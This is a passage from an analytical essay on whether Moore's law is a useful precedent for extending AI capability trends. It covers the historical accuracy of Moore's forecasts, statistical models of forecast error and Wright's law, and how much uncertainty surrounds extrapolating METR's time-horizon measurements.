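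The estimate covers only chips that, like today's, lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible computing, which recovers most of that energy, could in principle go beyond the limit, but it is very hard to build. The estimate also leaves out optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory.

Energy use limits how cheap compute can become, even if chips cost almost nothing to make. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If the hardware became free but its efficiency did not improve, an operation would still cost one-eleventh as much as before.

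## Moore's law as a precedent for extending AI trends

Some people also cite Moore's law to argue that AI progress will continue. They reason that if one exponential trend lasted half a century, recent trends in AI might last too. The record of other technologies gives this argument some support, but only for forecasts with wide margins of error. The chip trend also lasted under conditions that AI only partly shares.

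### How Moore's forecasts turned out

Moore had little data for his 1965 forecast, which he later called a "lucky guess". A year earlier he had heard Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predict 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer by 1974. According to *Moore on Moore*, he thought this ridiculous because his own company was struggling to fit more than a handful on a one-inch wafer. He then plotted a few points of his own and extended the line by ten years because the magazine had asked for a ten-year forecast.

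The choice of data already affected Moore's original forecast. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the 1965 article combines two arguments. One uses the number of components at which the cost per component was lowest, which rose from 10 in 1962 to 50 in 1965. The other uses actual chips going back to 1959, from which Moore took his yearly doubling. Extending the lowest-cost counts to 1975 gives about 10,700 components, while yearly doubling gives 51,200.

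Chip complexity doubled nine times in the ten years to 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. Moore had predicted growth of about a thousandfold, roughly twice the actual increase.

Moore's 1975 revision had a firmer basis, because he had divided past growth into its causes and seen that one of them was running out. He expected yearly doubling to last a few more years, while a dense new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device (CCD), used up the remaining wasted space. But CCD memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, as Mollick recounts, and growth slowed almost at once to the rate Moore had expected later. Chips in the late 1970s therefore had fewer components than he had predicted.

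Moore also expected chips with several million components within ten years. By the mid-1980s Intel had developed a one-megabit DRAM, which has about two million components if each bit counts as one transistor and one capacitor.

### Did the law survive by reinterpretation?

Tuomi argues that Moore's law was never valid and that it seemed to hold because people kept changing its meaning. In 1965 it described the chip with the cheapest components, and by 1975 it described the most complex chip available. Moore's example for 1975 was a CCD memory chip with 16,384 bits. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but used 64,000 when he calculated what had caused the growth, and Tuomi found no chip with that many components.

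Progress was much slower by the original standard of lowest cost. Chip makers introduced DRAMs with 16,384 bits in 1976, but shipments suggest that 1983 is a better date for their lowest cost. An increase from 50 components in 1965 to about 33,000 in 1983 is a doubling every 23 months, not every 12.

Transistor counts in Intel's processors did not follow a steady trend either. They doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. Counts then jumped because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. One Celeron processor went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months in 1998.

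Tuomi is right that the definition shifted and the pace varied, but "never valid" is too strong. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives 52 million in 2000, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million. The two-year rule was therefore accurate over 29 years but poor over many shorter periods, although transistor counts returned to the trend partly because designers had changed what they put on a processor.

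In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) removed the effect of chip size by measuring transistor density, using the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards. Six S-shaped curves fitted the data better than smooth exponential growth did. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely grew for at least three. Some of the waves may be noise, because six curves have 18 adjustable numbers and the data has at most 55 yearly points. If the pattern is real, a forecaster who looked only at a fast period would have measured a doubling time of about 1.8 years, while one who looked only at a pause might have concluded that scaling had ended.

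### How forecast errors grow

A single success can't show whether exponential trends usually last. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from chemicals to DNA sequencing. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

**log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise**

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the noise. A bad year shifts the whole future path, whereas fitting a straight line assumes costs return to the line. The forecast is the latest cost plus μ for each year ahead. The estimate of μ is the total change over the record divided by the record's length.

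Suppose the record covers m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead. Each future year adds noise with variance K², which gives τK² in total. The estimate of μ is also uncertain, with variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that error by τ. Squaring gives τ²K²/m. Together:

**expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

A forecaster who also estimates K from the same record must multiply this by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The correction is meaningless with three or fewer yearly changes.

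For transistors, μ was −0.50, which means that cost fell by 39 per cent a year, and K was 0.24. The 38-year record contains 37 yearly changes. A ten-year forecast based on them predicts a 148-fold fall in cost, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4. With only five yearly changes, the typical error would be a factor of 6.4.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only the previous six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the error in the transistor example from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.3. Forecasts improved with longer records, at least up to 16 years. Few technologies had enough data to test longer records.

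Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using the full record, including the years they were about to forecast. Their results therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and nobody can know in advance that AI will be one of them. However, the data include several abrupt changes of trend, so the measured forecast errors already account for breaks as frequent as those in the past.

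Trend forecasts don't consistently err in one direction. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than predicted at long horizons, though the difference was not significant up to 11 years ahead. In a comparison described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), both experts and statistical models tended to underestimate how quickly the costs of six energy technologies would fall.

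### Time or effort: Wright's law

In a random walk with drift, progress depends only on time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from a study of aircraft, that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made in total:

**log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production**

If ω is −0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several such formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a simple exponential trend was nearly as accurate because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant r a year, Wright's law predicts that the logarithm of cost changes by a constant ωr a year, so cost also follows an exponential trend.

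Wright's law and the exponential trend give different forecasts when production growth slows. If the growth rate r halves, costs fall half as fast under Wright's law but as fast as before under the exponential trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed that Wright's law can forecast better only if production has grown unevenly in the past, which is rare.

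AI forecasters face the same choice. Extrapolating capability by date assumes that progress depends on time, while models of a compute slowdown assume that it depends on compute. Compute has grown so steadily that it is hard to tell from past data which assumption is right. Evidence from other technologies is also inconclusive. Lafond and colleagues cite work in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. They also note that falling costs can increase experience, since cheaper products sell in larger numbers.

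When Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined time and effort, it fitted past costs well but made large, erratic forecasting errors. This is a reason to distrust AI forecasts that use only a few years' data to estimate how much progress came from time and how much from compute.

### Extending METR's time horizons

The 50% time horizon is the most widely extended AI trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a different doubling time for each starting year. The table extends each trend from 320 minutes, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

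| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 92 hours | about 1,600 hours |

The two-year forecasts range from under two working weeks to most of a working year.

The error formula requires a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Time horizons growing 3.6-fold a year have a logarithmic rate of 1.29, which would make K about 1.0. This estimate extrapolates well beyond their data, because the fastest technology they studied, DNA sequencing, had a rate of only 0.84, and they measured costs rather than capabilities. The calculation below therefore uses both this K and half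 of it.

For a forecast two years ahead from a six-year record, the bracket in the formula is 2 + 4/6 = 2.67, and the typical error is a factor of 5.1 if K is 1.0 and 2.3 if K is 0.5. With a two-year record, the bracket is 2 + 4/2 = 4, and the typical error rises to a factor of 7.4 if K is 1.0 and 2.7 if K is 0.5. The forecasts from the 2019 and 2024 trends differ by a factor of 22, so the choice of where the trend starts affects the forecast more than the noise around the trend does.

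The formula can't be used to choose how much of the record to include, because it assumes that the drift never changes. If that is true, the longest record is best, but if reasoning models permanently sped up progress in 2024, the older data are misleading. With K at 1.0, two years of growth at the faster rate would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the long-run trend. That is unusual but not extraordinary, especially as people chose the window after noticing the acceleration. With K at 0.5, it would be 4.4 standard deviations above the trend, and chance would be a poor explanation.

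Measurement adds further uncertainty. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. The estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Of the 228 tasks in the new set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

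Newer models are even harder to place because the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which came about half a year after Claude Opus 4.5, was at least 16 hours, at the limit of reliable measurement. By then the 2019 trend implied about 10 hours and the 2024 trend about 22. The result favours a trend faster than the 2019 one, but with K at 1.0 it is still within the 2019 trend's normal error. Because the estimate is a lower bound, it is also unclear how far above 16 hours the true figure was.

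### What kept the chip trend going

Chip makers worked to keep density doubling. *Moore on Moore* argues that a public timetable let suppliers and customers prepare for each generation of chips together. If a company moved too fast, the technology might fail, and if the industry moved too slowly, new chips would not attract enough buyers to pay for the next factories. From the 1990s the industry's roadmap made this coordination explicit.

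Tuomi doubts that Moore's law drove progress. He credits unusual economic conditions, above all a market that for decades absorbed almost anything chip makers could produce. He also found that the roadmap's 2001 edition defined the law as a doubling every 18 months, while its short-term forecast for processors assumed one every three years. The target was therefore flexible, but coordination could still have helped, since each supplier needs to know when the others will be ready, whatever the exact pace.

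Scaling laws are a partial counterpart in AI. They let developers estimate a larger model's loss before training it, which helps justify ordering chips and building data centres years ahead. This planning covers capabilities much less well than inputs, since there is no public roadmap of the problems that researchers have to solve for time horizons to double again.

The other support for Moore's law was rising research effort, where the comparison is less favourable to AI. The chip industry's research effort grew 18-fold in 43 years. The cost of training frontier language models, growing 3.5-fold a year, rises 18-fold in about 28 months. Transistor counts doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort, whereas since 2019 time horizons have doubled about once for every doubling of training cost. Training cost is not the same as research effort, nor is doubling the time horizon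 equivalent to doubling the number of transistors. Still, AI's trend depends on inputs that are growing far too fast for their growth to be sustained for decades.

### Which trend a forecast extends

Someone who predicted in 2000 that Moore's law would continue was right about transistor density but wrong about processor speed, which largely stopped improving around 2004. Tuomi had warned in the early 2000s that people were using "Moore's law" to refer to separate claims about the number of components on a chip, the power of a processor, the power of a whole computer and the price of computing, even though evidence for one of these claims was not evidence for the others.

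The term "AI progress" is just as ambiguous. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index measure it on different scales, and neither measures how much more a firm could produce by using AI. METR chose its tasks to represent skills used in research and software engineering, so even a correct forecast of its time horizon may be of little use for predicting how well AI will do in nursing or construction. A forecast can be checked only if it specifies the measure, the kind of task and the required success rate. The success rate matters because a model's 80% time horizon is much shorter than its 50% time horizon.

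### How forecasters use trends in 2026

Forecasters still usually start by simply extending the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after making forecasts for the year, the employee thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative. The later figure of at least 16 hours supports that judgement.

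Other forecasters expect the trend to bend upwards as AI systems take over AI research. METR's progress report mentions a staff member's model of when this work will be almost fully automated, a simplified version of a larger one called the AI Futures Model. The basic feedback can be added to the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, in which algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. Suppose that better algorithms also increase research input, in proportion to their quality raised to the power φ. Progress then keeps accelerating without any outside help if

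**φ × λ/β > 1**

If algorithms have improved 3-fold a year while research compute grew 5-fold, λ/β is about 0.68, and φ must be above roughly 1.5 for progress to keep accelerating. Each doubling of algorithmic quality would then have to multiply research input by at least 2.8. If algorithms have improved 10-fold a year, φ only has to exceed about 0.7. Automation still speeds up progress below the threshold. With λ/β at 0.68 and φ at 0.5, progress settles at a constant rate about 1.5 times as high as without the feedback. The argument for an upward bend therefore depends on λ/β and φ, which researchers have not measured well and can't infer from a history of steady growth.

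Forecasters who expect a trend to bend downward usually point to an input whose growth is about to slow. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If total compute grows 4-fold a year and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1 to 50 per cent in two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth must fall back towards 4-fold. The post nevertheless treats the current pace as a sign that artificial general intelligence could be about three years away.

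This is the kind of reasoning behind Moore's 1975 revision, which correctly predicted the new rate but was wrong about when it would begin. Forecasts of an AI slowdown have a similar problem with timing, and METR's current tasks may be too short to show when a slowdown begins.
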